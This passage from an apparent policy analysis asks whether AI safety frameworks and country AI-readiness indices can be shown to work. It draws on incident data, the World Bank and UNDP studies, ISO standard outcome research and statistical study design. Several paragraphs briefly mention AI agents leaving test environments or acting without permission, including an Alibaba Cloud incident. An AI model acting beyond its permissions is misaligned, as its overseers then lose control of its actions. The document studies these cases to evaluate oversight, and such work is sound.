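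Mistral's last place is also hard to interpret. The institute contrasts it with the EU's leading role in regulation, but the AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, including the ones at the top of the table. The ranking therefore doesn't test whether the Act works.

### What incidents with AI agents can show

Incidents, such as an agent leaving its test environment or acting without permission, are in some ways better evidence than a grade, because something went wrong. The index mentions one at Alibaba Cloud involving "agentic behaviors without permission". The experts thought the company had handled it properly, even though it has no published framework.

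An incident can disprove a claim that certain safeguards always hold. It can show how quickly a company notices a problem, whom it tells and what it changes. It can also show that a rule does not cover the models that matter, which was Sam McCandlish's point about the Hugging Face incident and the American compute threshold.

Incidents are much less useful for comparing frameworks. Suppose one company reports three incidents in a million agent runs, and another reports one in 100,000. The first reports more incidents but at less than a third of the rate, and companies rarely publish the number of runs needed to calculate that rate. The first company may also have better monitoring. If the second had ten incidents and noticed only one, counting reports would penalise the first for detecting more of its incidents.

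Many frameworks also concentrate on the decision to release a model, but agents can cause trouble before then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. An incident during that period would be good evidence that the checks before public release come too late, though it would be little evidence of whether they work.

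### Do readiness scores predict anything?

Country readiness assessments are simpler to test in principle. If a high score means that a country is prepared for AI, that country should later adopt AI faster or govern it better than countries with lower scores.

The closest study to a direct test, the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), compares one index with another. It sets the IMF's scores for 125 countries against a measure of economic complexity, which is high when a country exports many sophisticated products and publishes advanced research. The correlation was 0.89, so complexity accounts for 79% of the variation in the IMF scores. Among 69 middle-income countries, in an analysis weighted by population, it accounts for only 45%.

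Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic indicators and found that a country's life expectancy, higher education and economic size in 1960 were among the best predictors of its AI score in 2023. None of these can reflect AI policy, so the index seems to measure largely whether a country has long been rich, educated and stable. Those conditions may well help a country use AI, but a government could have learned most of this without an AI index.

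The index adds information through the part of the score that complexity doesn't explain. Mandon calls a country an "overperformer" if its score is fairly high for its income group and higher than its complexity predicts. Overperformers include Singapore, Malaysia and Rwanda, while Kenya scores lower than predicted. He attributes the difference partly to policy, which is plausible, especially for middle-income countries. But a country can also score higher than predicted because the IMF gives credit for something that has little effect on the use of AI.

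Later data could settle this. If the index measures something real, Rwanda should adopt AI faster than its economy alone would suggest, and Kenya more slowly. Mandon doesn't test this, but he cites research by Liu and Wang, who found that middle-income countries were using generative AI more than the size of their economies would predict. Predictions based only on wealth can therefore be wrong, though this doesn't show whether the IMF's score would have predicted use more accurately.

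UNDP's report on 26 country assessments is not enough to answer the question either, because the countries are not a representative sample. UNDP assessed countries whose governments asked for it and where an assessment fitted UNDP's own priorities. A single assessment can produce an overall score, such as Guatemala's 2.0 out of 5, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN financing body.

The report is more useful for its argument that many countries are already past the stage of preparing. Ministries buy AI through ordinary procurement and receive it in software they already use. UNDP therefore treats readiness as a diagnosis of what is holding a country back or making it dependent on a supplier. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), based on work in eleven countries and territories, found that governments make many of their most important decisions about AI in procurement offices and vendor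 contracts. An index based on whether a country has an AI strategy would miss these decisions. A diagnosis can help a government without predicting anything, but testing it would require a second visit to see whether the problems it identified had been fixed.

### Older standards with a longer record

Of the sources the AI frameworks developed from, management-system standards have the most relevant outcome studies, because researchers could compare thousands of factories and companies that adopted the standards with others that did not.

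In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. The standard requires a company to set environmental goals and procedures but does not limit pollution. They compared more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for each facility's past emissions and record of obeying the law.

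*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and jobs grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The benefits were clearest for the business, which is a warning for AI because a company can gain a lot from a well-run system without making anyone much safer.

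The main difficulty in all such studies is that companies choose whether to adopt. Suppose certified factories cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, while uncertified ones cut theirs from 100 to 90. Certification could explain the extra 10-tonne cut. But if the certified factories had recently hired better managers, who wanted the certificate and would have made the extra cut without it, certification had no effect. Matching and statistical controls reduce this problem, but they can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

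Companies that adopt a voluntary code can also do worse than those that don't. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in the United States after the Bhopal disaster, and in its early years it had neither outside audits nor real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. ISO 14001, by contrast, requires an outside audit for certification. The two programmes differ in other ways, so this does not prove that audits made the difference, but it fits the view that voluntary codes need someone to check compliance. Most AI frameworks currently look more like early Responsible Care than ISO 14001 in how compliance is checked.

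### What a decisive study would need

A convincing study of AI frameworks would need to compare an outcome that matters between developers that use a framework and developers that do not, with good reason to think the two groups would otherwise have had similar results. It should also start measuring before the framework takes effect.

The state laws do not offer such a comparison, even though Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California does not, because the large developers sell in both states and will be subject to both laws. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue limit would be better in theory, but there may be few of them.

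The small numbers of developers and serious incidents make it very difficult to test directly whether a framework works. Suppose twelve developers each have one serious incident a year on average, and a good framework halves that rate. If six of them adopt it, the expected totals are three incidents a year among adopters and six among the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Researchers would need about eight years of data to have an 80% probability of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, and by then both the models and the frameworks would have changed.

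Data on near misses would help, as it does in aviation. If near misses are ten times as common as serious incidents and the framework halves them too, the same study would take about nine months. The study would work only if all the developers counted near misses in the same way and reported how much their models were used. Otherwise, a developer that started looking for near misses because of its framework would seem to become less safe.

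A single developer could also test parts of its own framework. It could randomly assign some of its internal agents to stricter monitoring and have outside testers, who do not know which agents are which, count how often each group breaks the rules. Random assignment would remove self-selection, and thousands of agent runs would provide enough data. Unlike ratings of the framework's text, the experiment would show whether one safeguard works, though not whether the whole framework prevents disasters.
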